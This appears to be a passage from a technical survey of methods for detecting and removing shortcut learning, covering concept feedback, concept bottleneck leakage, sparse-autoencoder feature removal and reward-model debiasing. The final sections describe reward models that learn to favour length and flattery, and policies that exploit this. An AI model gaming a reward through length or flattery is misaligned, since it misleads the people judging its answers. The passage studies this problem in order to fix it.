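Training uses the usual loss on the rules and final labels, and also the labelled examples if there are enough to set some aside. In an ordinary network, the rule loss treats every concept that would satisfy the rules much the same. With prototypes, the rule loss pulls an input mainly towards concepts whose labelled examples the input already resembles. Andolfi and Giunchiglia give the example of a picture of a dog and rules such as "a dog or a cat is a mammal". With prototypes, the training signals for "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark"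 are about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005 in size, whereas in an ordinary network all four are about 1.0.

For a set of alternative concepts, such as the ten digits, the method needs labelled examples of at least two. It places the prototypes for concepts without examples at random around the average of the known prototypes.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested the method on rsbench with one labelled example per concept. They measured the F1 score averaged over the concepts, which is high only if the model identifies most instances of each concept with few false positives.

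| Task | Concept F1: standard DeepProbLog | Concept F1: DeepProbLog with prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 4% | 96% |
| Kand-Logic (visual logic) | 25% | 94% |

These are large gains for so few labels. The theory behind them assumes that inputs with the same concept form a cluster, separate from the clusters of other concepts. If they do, labelling one example per concept rules out as many possible shortcuts as labelling every example.

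This assumption fits handwritten digits well but is harder to meet in street scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report significant improvements on BDD-OIA, the driving task with real dashcam images. But Marconato and colleagues list four methods tested on this task, including full concept labels and prototypes, and none removed every reasoning shortcut. Pedestrians vary in size, position and clothing, and often appear alongside traffic lights, so a few examples may not be enough to separate the two concepts.

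## What is gained when people correct concepts and rules instead of pixels?

A mask can't separate two properties of the same object, which is why masks worked less well against the colour tint on the clothing images. People can separate them by correcting named concepts instead. In one experiment, correcting concepts raised accuracy on a shifted test set by almost ten points, while masks had barely helped an ordinary network. But the model needs concepts that people can name, and its predictions may depend on information that the names don't cover.

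*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) uses ColorMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, to illustrate the problem. Each digit has its own colour in the training images, but the colours are shuffled or inverted in the test images. A small convolutional network reached 100% accuracy in training but only 23% on the test images. When given a zero in the colour of the training nines, it predicted "nine", and its Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero.

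The map shows the right object, so a person has nothing to redraw, and masking the digit would hide its shape as well as its colour. Stammer and colleagues report that CDEP, the penalty based on contextual decomposition, reached only 31% accuracy on the version with inverted colours. Adding copies of the digits in random colours could break the correlation, but someone would first have to work out that colour was the problem, which the map doesn't show.

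### From an image to a table of attributes

Stammer and colleagues built a model with two parts. The first part, Slot Attention, separates a scene into objects and estimates the shape, size, colour, material and position of each. It outputs a table with a row for each object and a column for each possible attribute, such as "cube" or "gray". The second part, a Set Transformer, is a neural network that classifies the scene from this table, regardless of the order of the rows.

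The explanation scores the entries of this table instead of the pixels. It uses integrated gradients, this time on a path from an empty table to the real one:

IGⱼ = zⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂g(αz)/∂zⱼ dα

Here zⱼ is entry j of the table z, g is the score for a class, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The system keeps the positive scores. For a large gray cube, the explanation might be "large 0.2, cube 0.3, gray 0.9". The system also highlights the object in the image, so a person can see which cube the scores are for.

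The person replies with a logical statement, such as "if an image belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube". The software turns the statement into a second table, A, with a 1 for each attribute that should count and a 0 for the others. The statement can apply to one image, one class or the whole dataset. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss, as in the interactive loop described earlier:

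L = λ₁ · (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²

where e_id is the explanation's score for attribute d in image i, and N is the number of images. For the gray cube, the squared differences are 0.8² + 0.7² + 0.9² = 1.94. If the scores changed to 0.9 for "large", 0.9 for "cube" and 0.1 for "gray", the sum would fall to 0.03.

### Correcting concepts in CLEVR-Hans

To test the system, the researchers created CLEVR-Hans, a collection of computer-generated scenes with several objects. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

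- Class 1 has a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always gray in training but can be any colour in the test.
- Class 2 has a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in training but can also be rubber in the test.
- Class 3 has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no shortcut.

CLEVR-Hans7 has seven classes, four of them with shortcuts, and some of its class rules involve positions. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The ordinary test images contain the same shortcuts as the training images.

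| Model | Hans3: ordinary test | Hans3: shifted test | Hans7: ordinary test | Hans7: shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Plain network, corrected with masks | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Neuro-symbolic model, corrected with concepts | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

On CLEVR-Hans3, the masks made the plain network's maps highlight the relevant objects more clearly, but accuracy on the shifted test set rose by only half a point. The masks correctly marked the gray cube as relevant but did not stop the network from using the cube's colour.

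The neuro-symbolic model was 11.4 points more accurate than the plain network before anyone corrected it, and 21 points more accurate afterwards. Its recogniser had trained on scenes from the original CLEVR dataset with labels for the objects, which the plain network did not have. The fairest measure of the concept feedback's effect is therefore the neuro-symbolic model's own rise in accuracy, from 81.7% to 91.3%.

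Concept feedback did less well on CLEVR-Hans7, where it added 4.0 points and masks added 4.8. But the neuro-symbolic model had less room to improve, and concept feedback removed 44% of its errors, compared with 31% for the masks. The shortcuts were also weaker in this dataset. Stammer and colleagues suggest that large gray cubes appeared more often in other classes, so gray was less useful for recognising class 1.

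Training on labelled objects also largely protects the recogniser from the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues describe. The recogniser still made mistakes, but when the researchers gave the reasoning part the true attributes instead, the corrected model was almost perfect on the shifted test.

The feedback was simulated and contained the true rule for every class. Anyone who knew these rules could have applied them directly to the table of attributes, without training a reasoning part. The experiment shows that training can use such feedback, but a person who finds a shortcut will usually know much less.

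### What happened when the only rule was "never use gray"?

In a more realistic case, the person knows only that gray should never matter. Stammer and colleagues turned this into one rule for all images and classes, and used Ross and colleagues' loss to penalise gradients on the "gray" column. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test set, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Classes | Without the rule | With the rule |
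|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 53.0% ± 9.6 | 83.5% ± 8.4 |
| All three classes | 81.7% ± 3.1 | 83.3% ± 6.5 |
| Classes 2 and 3, calculated from the rows above | 96.1% | 83.1% |

The rule worked well for class 1, where gray was the shortcut. But overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, so the other two classes must have got worse. The classes are the same size, so overall accuracy is the average of the three. Average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 therefore fell by about 13 points, from (3 × 81.71 − 52.98)/2 = 96.1% before the correction to (3 × 83.26 − 83.50)/2 = 83.1% after it.

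Stammer and colleagues describe the overall gain as minor, but it is much smaller than the variation between runs, so five runs can't show whether the rule helped overall. The gain for class 1, however, is far larger than that variation.

It isn't clear why the other classes suffered. The uncorrected model may have treated the absence of a gray cube as evidence for classes 2 and 3. If so, the rule removed a clue the model had been using for all three classes. A developer who checked only class 1 would have thought the correction was a success.

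### Reading a shortcut off a trained network's rules

Developers often have an ordinary network with no table of attributes to correct. *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents a three-step method that extracts rules from such a network to find and remove its shortcuts.

The first step is to detect the spurious correlations. The researchers train a small model to predict named concepts, such as "forest" or the colour of a bird's wing, from the network's internal features. A selector then sends each image either to an "expert" or to a residual network. The expert is a simple model that derives the network's answer from the concepts, and its reasoning can be written as a first-order logic rule, a statement about the properties of an object. The residual network handles the remaining images, and the software repeats the process on these until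 the experts cover at least 90% of all images. In the Waterbirds dataset, one rule showed that "forest" had contributed when the network misclassified a waterbird as a landbird.

In the second step, elimination, the researchers treat the background as metadata, meaning extra information about each image, and insert metadata normalization layers into the network. These layers use regression to estimate how the metadata affects the network's features, then subtract that effect. For example, if a forest background raises a feature by 2 units, the layer subtracts those 2 units. The researchers then train the network further with these layers in place.

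In the third step, verification, they extract the rules again and check whether the background still appears in them. The table shows the results on Waterbirds.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Network after metadata normalization | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Extracted experts with the residual network | 90.2% | 92.1% |

The second row is strong evidence that normalization changed the network's behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues report 90.6% worst-group accuracy for group DRO, which uses group labels but no explanations. The last row can't be right as it stands, because worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average over all groups on the same images.

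The new rules contained no background concepts, but this is limited evidence that the network stopped using them. The experts receive only concepts that the small model predicts with at least 70% accuracy. After normalization, the background concepts fell below that threshold, so they couldn't have appeared in the rules even if the network still used them to some extent.

Someone had to include the background among the labelled concepts. Metadata normalization needs only those labels, so the rules' contribution was to identify the shortcut. The rules only approximate the network. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, the experts and residual network together scored 2 to 5 points below the original network.

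### Training a network away from unwanted concepts

*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) also extracts rules, but people then decide which concepts the network should use. Teso and colleagues call such rules global explanations because they summarise a whole model, whereas an attribution map explains one prediction.

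The rules come from the filters in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to certain visual patterns. The software counts a filter as "on" for an image if its response is above a threshold. It names each filter after the objects it responds to most, using images in which people have outlined and labelled the objects. A rule-learning program then looks for short rules that predict the class from which filters are on. For a network that distinguished desert roads from streets, one rule used the sky to recognise a desert road.

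A person looks through the rules and lists undesired and desired concepts for each class. For desert roads, the undesired concepts were sky and buildings, and the desired ones were ground, sand and desert. The software represents each concept by the average response of its filters to the ten images that activate them most. It then retrains the network with an added loss:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ λ_B Σ_b cos(rᵢⱼ, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(rᵢⱼ, r_g) ]

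Here rᵢⱼ is the response of filter j to image i, r_b represents an undesired concept and r_g a desired one. The loss falls when the filters respond less like "sky" and more like "sand". The researchers set λ_B to 0.05 and λ_G to 0.001, which put much more weight on avoiding undesired concepts than on learning desired ones. Because a filter might switch from detecting blue sky to detecting clouds, the software re-extracted the rules and updated the concept vectors every five passes through the data.

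The method was tested on six sets of two or three classes from Places, a collection of scene photographs. In the table, "undesired" is the share of classified training images for which the rules used an undesired concept. Accuracy is the rules' accuracy, not the network's. Agreement is how often the rules gave the same answer as the network.

| Classes | Undesired: before → after | Accuracy: before → after | Agreement: before → after |
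|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, street | 46% → 0% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 96% |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 66% → 47% | 86% → 78% | 87% → 74% |
| Average of all six sets | 45% → 19% | 89% → 87% | 90% → 83% |

The method clearly changed the rules and made them about two-thirds shorter. But after the correction, the rules gave a different answer from the network on 17% of images, up from 10%, so they had become a less reliable guide to what the network used. In the set with bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the answers differed on about a quarter of images. Some of the apparent improvement could come from this mismatch.

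Padalkar and colleagues point out that lower accuracy on the current data could mean higher accuracy on photographs from other sources. But they didn't test the network on such photographs, so we can't tell from these results whether it works better without relying on the sky.

A newer method searches for images on which a trained network breaks a rule. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, attach simple concept detectors to the network's internal layers and write rules such as

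red ∧ octagonal → stop_sign

where ∧ means "and". The software looks for a tiny change to an image that makes the network break the rule, for instance by recognising "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". Developers then retrain the network on these altered images. With the rule ¬octagonal → ¬stop_sign, where ¬ means "not", the search can also find an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although its detector no longer recognises an octagon. An ordinary search for wrong labels would miss this case.

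Dankworth and colleagues report that their method removed unwanted associations better than ordinary retraining on altered images, and made the networks about as robust. But a rule can also fail because the concept detector made a mistake. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) found that such detectors can depend on the background. When the researchers pasted aeroplanes onto new backgrounds, one kind of detector located them about 20% less accurately indoors than on arbitrary backgrounds, and about 11% more accurately in fields.

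### Correcting one concept at a time

A *concept bottleneck model* lets users correct the concepts it predicts while they are using it. One network, the concept encoder, predicts concepts such as "webbed feet" from the image, and a second, the label predictor, predicts the label from those concepts. Developers can train the two networks separately, one after the other, or together.

If the encoder gives "webbed feet" a probability of 0.2 for a bird that clearly has them, a person can change the value to 1, and the label predictor recalculates the label. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that people can also use such corrections to share their knowledge with the model. For example, a radiologist could tell it that an X-ray shows bone spurs.

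This kind of correction, called an *intervention*, changes one prediction but not the model's weights, so the encoder may make the same mistake on the next picture. Some models learn to reuse earlier interventions, but the standard method doesn't remove a shortcut from the model.

### How can a concept carry hidden information?

A concept's value can contain information about things other than that concept, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a concept bottleneck model for the bird photographs has only one concept, "large bird", and that half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds are large. A bird's size then doesn't help predict the label, but the encoder could still pass on information about the background by varying the concept's value slightly.

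| Photograph | Value for "large bird" | Concept after rounding | Label derived from the unrounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bird on water | 0.9 | large | waterbird |
| Large bird on land | 0.7 | large | landbird |
| Small bird on water | 0.3 | small | waterbird |
| Small bird on land | 0.1 | small | landbird |

The rounded concept value is right for every photograph. The label is right for 98% of ordinary photographs, because the label predictor has learned that unrounded values of 0.9 and 0.3 mean water. A person who reads "large bird: yes" would not know that the model is using the background.

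*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that knows only the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In this example, Λ is 98 − 50 = 48 percentage points. Another common definition uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks information about the label if

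I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the value the model gives the concept, C is its true value and Y is the label. The bird's true size gives 0 bits of information about the label, while the model's value gives about 0.86 bits, out of a possible 1.

Leakage also makes corrections unpredictable. For example, a small waterbird on water might have a size value of 0.3. A person who sees that the bird is small correctly sets the value to 0. That is closest to 0.1, which the label predictor has learned to associate with land, so the predictor wrongly changes its answer from "waterbird" to "landbird".

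A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four types of concept model, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a model's concepts match their names, because a model with many concepts can be accurate even if the names mean nothing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that if a simple linear classifier can separate the classes using a network's features, enough random "concepts" will usually preserve that separation, and the number needed grows in proportion to the number of features. The paper proposes making predictions through a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts, so that less unintended information reaches any one decision.

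### Should developers try to eliminate leakage?

The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the bird example, this would hide the background completely and reduce accuracy to 50%. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes these "hard" models as a makeshift way to limit the information that passes through the concepts. Stammer and colleagues also rounded the shape, size and colour of each object, so that small differences in those values could not carry hidden information to the reasoning part of their model.

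As with the rules about webbed feet, though, the encoder can still use water to recognise the concept. The concept's value would be exactly 1, with no extra information encoded in its decimals, but it would still be based on the wrong evidence.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects that removing all leakage would make many models impractical. People can rarely list every concept a task needs. If the concepts for classifying animals don't include "scales", for instance, a model without leakage may be unable to recognise reptiles. Some extra information therefore has to reach the label predictor, either through the concept values or a separate channel. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and people can still correct its concepts. To encourage benign leakage, he proposes training the model to predict the label well when all its concepts have their true values.

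This is a good argument for allowing extra information, but it doesn't show that the information is legitimate. One condition for benign leakage is that the extra channel should contain the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the concepts. In the bird photographs, the water is a strong clue to the label, so a model could come close to meeting this condition by passing on the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a valid concern but regards them as a general problem of neural networks, and doesn't try to show that benign leakage avoids them.

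### When does a correct intervention make the answer worse?

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A model may have hundreds of concepts, and a person will usually check only a few. Training the model to do well when every concept is right doesn't guarantee that it will improve when a person corrects only some of them.

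Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its answer worse, even without leakage. Suppose a model has to add the digits 3 and 4, but reads them as 4 and 3. Its answer, 7, is right because the two errors cancel out. If a person corrects only the first digit, the model adds 3 and 3 and gets 6. Correcting the second digit as well brings the answer back to 7.

Verghese and colleagues define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

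η(S) = R_S − R_∅

where R_S is the average prediction error after correcting those concepts and R_∅ is the error with no corrections. A positive value means that the corrections made predictions worse on average. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when a model comes as close as one likes to meeting the conditions for benign leakage. The label predictor has learned to interpret each concept together with the extra information. If a person changes the concept but the extra information stays the same, the combination can lead to a different mistake.

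Verghese and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. They report that training with all concepts corrected reduced the harm from complete corrections but didn't reliably prevent harm from partial ones. Combining that training with the new penalty made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller, and the models stayed accurate. They also found more harm when the list of concepts was less complete.

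The way a person corrects a concept also affects the result. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested interventions on large photo datasets and counted both the errors they fixed and the correct answers they spoiled. Replacing the model's concept values with zeros and ones worked poorly. Slightly raising the values of concepts that were present gave a better balance between fixed and spoiled answers, because it added the person's knowledge without overwriting everything else in the model's representation. But if that representation contains a shortcut, a small adjustment leaves more of it in place than replacing the values would.

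## Do these methods work for language models and reward models?

These methods have worked in small tests. In one experiment, researchers switched off the parts of a language model that tracked gender, and a classifier built on that model became about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. For reward models, a 2025 method reduces reliance on shortcuts such as length, but someone has to list the shortcuts first.

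A pixel mask works when a shortcut has a location, as the copyright tag did. People can mark words in a text too, but removing every "she" from a biography isn't enough to hide someone's gender, because a first name, a women's college or a choice of adjectives can also reveal it. Length and flattery have no location to mark, so researchers have turned to features inside the model, which can respond to the same property however the text expresses it.

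### How can a person switch off part of a language model?

As a language model reads, each layer represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of features, using only a few of them at a time. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as words associated with women. In symbols,

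x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_k v_k + b + ε

where x is the activation, vᵢ is the direction that represents feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active, which is usually zero. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

Software switches off a feature by setting its fᵢ to zero. Suppose a classifier predicts "nurse" when its score is positive and "professor" when it is negative. A female professor's biography activates a "university" feature with strength 2 and a "female" feature with strength 3. If each unit of "university" lowers the score by 1 and each unit of "female" raises it by 1, the score is −2 + 3 = 1, and the classifier wrongly predicts "nurse". With the "female" feature off, the score is −2, so the classifier correctly predicts "professor".

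### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned this idea into a method called SHIFT. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which was tiny even then. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses. Gender therefore predicted the label perfectly, and nothing in the labels showed that the task was to recognise the profession. SHIFT has four steps:

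1. Software finds the features behind the classifier's predictions. For each feature, it estimates how much the prediction error would change if the feature were zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so it uses gradients to approximate the change. This left 67 features.
2. A person judges whether each feature is relevant. The researchers looked at the texts that activated a feature most strongly and at the words that became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession.
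3. Software switches off the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, the classifier trains further on the same biased data with those features still off.

The researchers then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%.

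| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT without further training | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also give the accuracy for people who fit the stereotype and people who don't. Accuracy for male professors and female nurses is profession accuracy plus agreement with gender minus 50 points. Accuracy for female professors and male nurses is profession accuracy minus agreement with gender plus 50 points. The original classifier was therefore 99% accurate for people who fit the stereotype and only 24.5% accurate for the others. After all four steps of SHIFT, these accuracies were 95% and 91%.

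The researchers also checked their own judgement. They used gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data, and switched those off instead. Profession accuracy was again 88.5%, so reading the features had worked as well as choosing them with labels. (The worst-group accuracy reported for this check, 62.9%, doesn't fit its other figures. With four equal groups, another group would need an accuracy above 100%.)

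SHIFT depended on the autoencoder. When the researchers tried to judge the model's individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none. Even switching off 55 neurons chosen with gender labels raised worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%.

Marks and colleagues say SHIFT works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. Reviewing a list of 67 features does make an unknown shortcut easier to find, because a feature for female-associated words appears on the list without anyone having to ask about gender. But the people judging the features had designed the test and knew what the shortcut was. Adebayo and colleagues' participants often missed shortcuts they had no reason to suspect, so someone new to the data might do worse. A shortcut could also be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which nobody can label and which was 1–15% of their variance in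 the SHIFT study.

### Blocking a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, blocks named concepts while a language model is learning a new task. Someone first identifies the directions in the model's activations that represent the unwanted concepts. During training, the software removes each of those directions from the activations:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

where v is a direction of length 1. If x is (3, 2) and v is (1, 0), for example, x′ is (0, 2). The model can't use the removed information to reduce its error, so it has to learn the task from something else.

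The last step of SHIFT gives some support for this idea, since it also trains a classifier with unwanted features switched off. Agreement with gender fell from 54% to 52% and worst-group accuracy rose by 13 points, even though the biased data could have taught the classifier to use gender again through some other feature. This might not always happen, because if the model also represents gender in a direction that nobody has identified, training on biased labels will favor using that direction.

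### What happens when a probe replaces the person?

Reading dozens of features for every classifier is a slow way to compare autoencoders. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, automated SHIFT and made it one of eight measures on which they compared more than 200 autoencoders. Their *spurious correlation removal* test also starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as male professors and female nurses. Instead of asking a person to judge the features, the researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts gender from the model's activations. They switch off the features that contribute most to the probe, 20 of them in the main results, and test the profession classifier on balanced data. The score is

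S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

where A_before and A_after are the classifier's accuracy before and after the features are switched off, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that the correction recovered all the lost accuracy. The figures for SHIFT without further training would give (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. The test covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with positive or negative sentiment as the shortcut.

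Most of the main results come from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, were best at separating a shortcut from the task when the number of active features was in the usual range. The original autoencoder design was worst. Matryoshka autoencoders rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than some others, so accurate rebuilding is a poor guide to how well an autoencoder separates the two.

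Larger dictionaries lowered the score for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a broad feature such as "female" splits into many narrow ones in a larger dictionary, which makes the whole concept harder to remove. The Matryoshka design generally improved with dictionary size on Gemma, but its advantage didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers think small models may represent concepts such as professions less robustly.

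The probe makes the test easy to run and repeat, but it changes what the test measures. The probe needs gender labels for people who don't fit the stereotype to tell gender from profession, because the two labels are identical in the biased data. SHIFT's main attraction was that it didn't need such data. The test also specifies the shortcut in advance, so it can't show whether a person would have noticed it.

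An autoencoder could score well with features that nobody can interpret, because the probe selects features without regard to whether people can interpret them. Karvonen and colleagues report that both people and a language model found the selected features interpretable and closely related to the intended concepts, but this doesn't show that a person would have picked them out of a longer list. A high score mainly means that the autoencoder represents gender separately from profession. SHIFT requires both that separation and a person who can recognise which features to remove.

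### Do newer autoencoders score higher?

Some do, but the gains depend on the model and settings. An autoencoder uses one direction to detect a feature and another to rebuild it, and in standard training the two can be almost unrelated. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces them to match by requiring their inner product to be 1. On Pythia-160M, this raised the spurious correlation removal score at every sparsity level tested. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly better when about 110 or fewer features were active at a time, and aligned training scored better above that. The paper plots these scores without giving exact values.

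Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the autoencoder has to be more selective. But their results on Gemma suggest that it helps more when more features are active, which makes the autoencoder less selective. Much of the advantage may also fall outside the range of active features that matters most to a human reviewer. According to Karvonen and colleagues, earlier work found the most interpretable features in autoencoders with 20 to 200 active at a time.

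In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combine several autoencoders instead of improving one. They either start each autoencoder from different random weights or train each new one on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They report that the combinations removed spurious correlations better than a single autoencoder did.

Autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, and each finds only some of those available. This is the reason for combining them, and it also matters for SHIFT, because a person who reads the features from only one autoencoder may never see the feature that carries the shortcut. Combining autoencoders makes this less likely but gives the person more features to read.

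### Letting a language model decide what to remove

A language model could do the reading instead. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify a picture by finding the closest description. Their method, SITH, needs neither an autoencoder nor any images to find the parts to remove. It examines the matrix that determines what information each of CLIP's attention heads passes on, and splits it into separate directions:

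W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U are the directions the head reads from, and the columns of V are the directions it writes to. The diagonal of Σ contains a weight for each pair of directions. The software describes each output direction with a short list of concepts. One list includes "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

GPT-5-mini then judged which lists were relevant to the task. For the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers set the weights of background-related directions to zero. The table shows the results without further training.

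| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of directions removed at random | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole attention heads removed, using an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing random directions made the model slightly worse, so the improvement came from choosing the right ones. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also reports better results on Waterbirds and celebrity photographs after suppressing autoencoder features in CLIP, with the best results in the middle layers.

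However, removing directions whose names match the unwanted concept doesn't always change much. Gentile and colleagues also tried to stop CLIP from returning violent or sexual material in searches. For unsafe caption queries, the matching safe image appeared in the top ten results 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after. For unsafe image queries, the matching safe caption appeared in the top ten 38.9% of the time before and 40.4% after. A version of CLIP trained for safety reached 46.3% and 62.3% on these two tests, although it started from a different base model.

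### Do language models judge features as people do?

The evidence is indirect. In another SAEBench measure, GPT-4o mini reads texts that activate a feature and describes the feature. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other texts activate the feature. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work that found that language models' judgements correlate with people's in this setting.

But describing a feature is easier than deciding whether a classifier should use it. For example, a feature that responds to maternity wards is easy to describe, but it could be good evidence that someone is a nurse, or it could mainly indicate that the person is a woman. Two people might disagree about whether to remove it, and a language model that describes it perfectly might still make the wrong choice.

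A readable description of a feature, like a plausible attribution map, can be a poor guide to what the model uses. It is also weak evidence that the feature does anything useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. GPT-4o mini's interpretability scores for the features they found were only slightly lower than for features from the trained model, but the autoencoders from the trained model were much better at removing spurious correlations.

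The Waterbirds results show that GPT-5-mini's judgements were useful, but they don't show whether people would have made the same choices. The background is also an easy case, because terms such as "ocean beach" and "surf culture" obviously don't describe a bird. In a stricter test, people and a language model would judge the same features, including ambiguous ones, for the same task, and researchers would then compare the edited models. Karvonen and colleagues chose a probe over a language model partly to avoid such a model's potential biases.

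### Reward models that prefer longer answers

Marks and colleagues also had language models trained on human feedback in mind. Their worry was that the training ratings might reflect people's approval just as well as good behaviour, which would leave the ratings unable to tell the two apart. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It gives each answer a score r, and the standard formula turns the difference into a probability:

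P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the model has learned to reward length, a language model trained to earn high rewards may write longer answers without making them better.

Ye and colleagues designed a method called PRISM to reduce several of these shortcuts at once. Someone has to name the shortcuts and provide a way to measure each one. The software measures length by counting characters, and variety of vocabulary by dividing the number of different words by the total. GPT-4o rates less concrete properties, such as how much an answer flatters or agrees with the user, from 0 to 10. People therefore don't have to label the answers, but PRISM doesn't specifically penalize shortcuts that aren't on the list.

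The reward model then trains on this loss, averaged over the pairs:

L = −log σ(r_A − r_B − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σⱼ corr(r, sⱼ)²

Here A is the answer people preferred, σ is the function in the previous formula, and sⱼ is the measured value of shortcut j. K is close to 1 if the two answers have similar shortcut values and close to 0 if the values are very different. The first term therefore requires a slightly larger difference in reward when the answers are about equally long and flattering, because those shortcuts then can't explain why people preferred A.

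This has only a small effect at the settings Ye and colleagues used. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1 and λ₁ is 0.1, the largest value they used in training. The first term is 0.313 if K is 0 and 0.341 if K is 1. At this value of λ₁, the adjustment increases the training signal from a pair by at most about 10.5%.

The second term penalises the shortcuts more directly, by measuring the correlation between the rewards and each shortcut over a batch of answers. If the correlation with length is 0.6, the penalty is 0.36λ₂. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 cuts the penalty to 0.01λ₂.

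The choice of properties matters because this term discourages the model from using any of them. Ye and colleagues' list includes creativity and helpfulness as well as flattery. Treating helpfulness as a shortcut is odd, since a reward model is supposed to favour helpful answers.

### Did the reward model improve?

On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, PRISM scored 87.8%. The same base model with standard training averaged 84.7% across the benchmark's four categories, and the best competing method scored 87.0%. PRISM's largest gain over standard training was in reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 93.1%.

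The results on RM-Bench, which includes subtle differences in content and style, are less clear. Ye and colleagues report an average of 71.0% for PRISM and 70.1% for the next best model. But PRISM's scores average 73.1% across the four subjects and 71.3% across the three difficulty levels, so the size of its lead is uncertain. The other models were also trained on different data from PRISM, so it is hard to credit the method for the difference.

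On the hardest questions in RM-Bench, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, less than the 50% expected from choosing between two answers at random. Another model reached 53.0%. PRISM's score suggests that something in these answers still misled the model, which is a reason to doubt that PRISM had removed its shortcuts.

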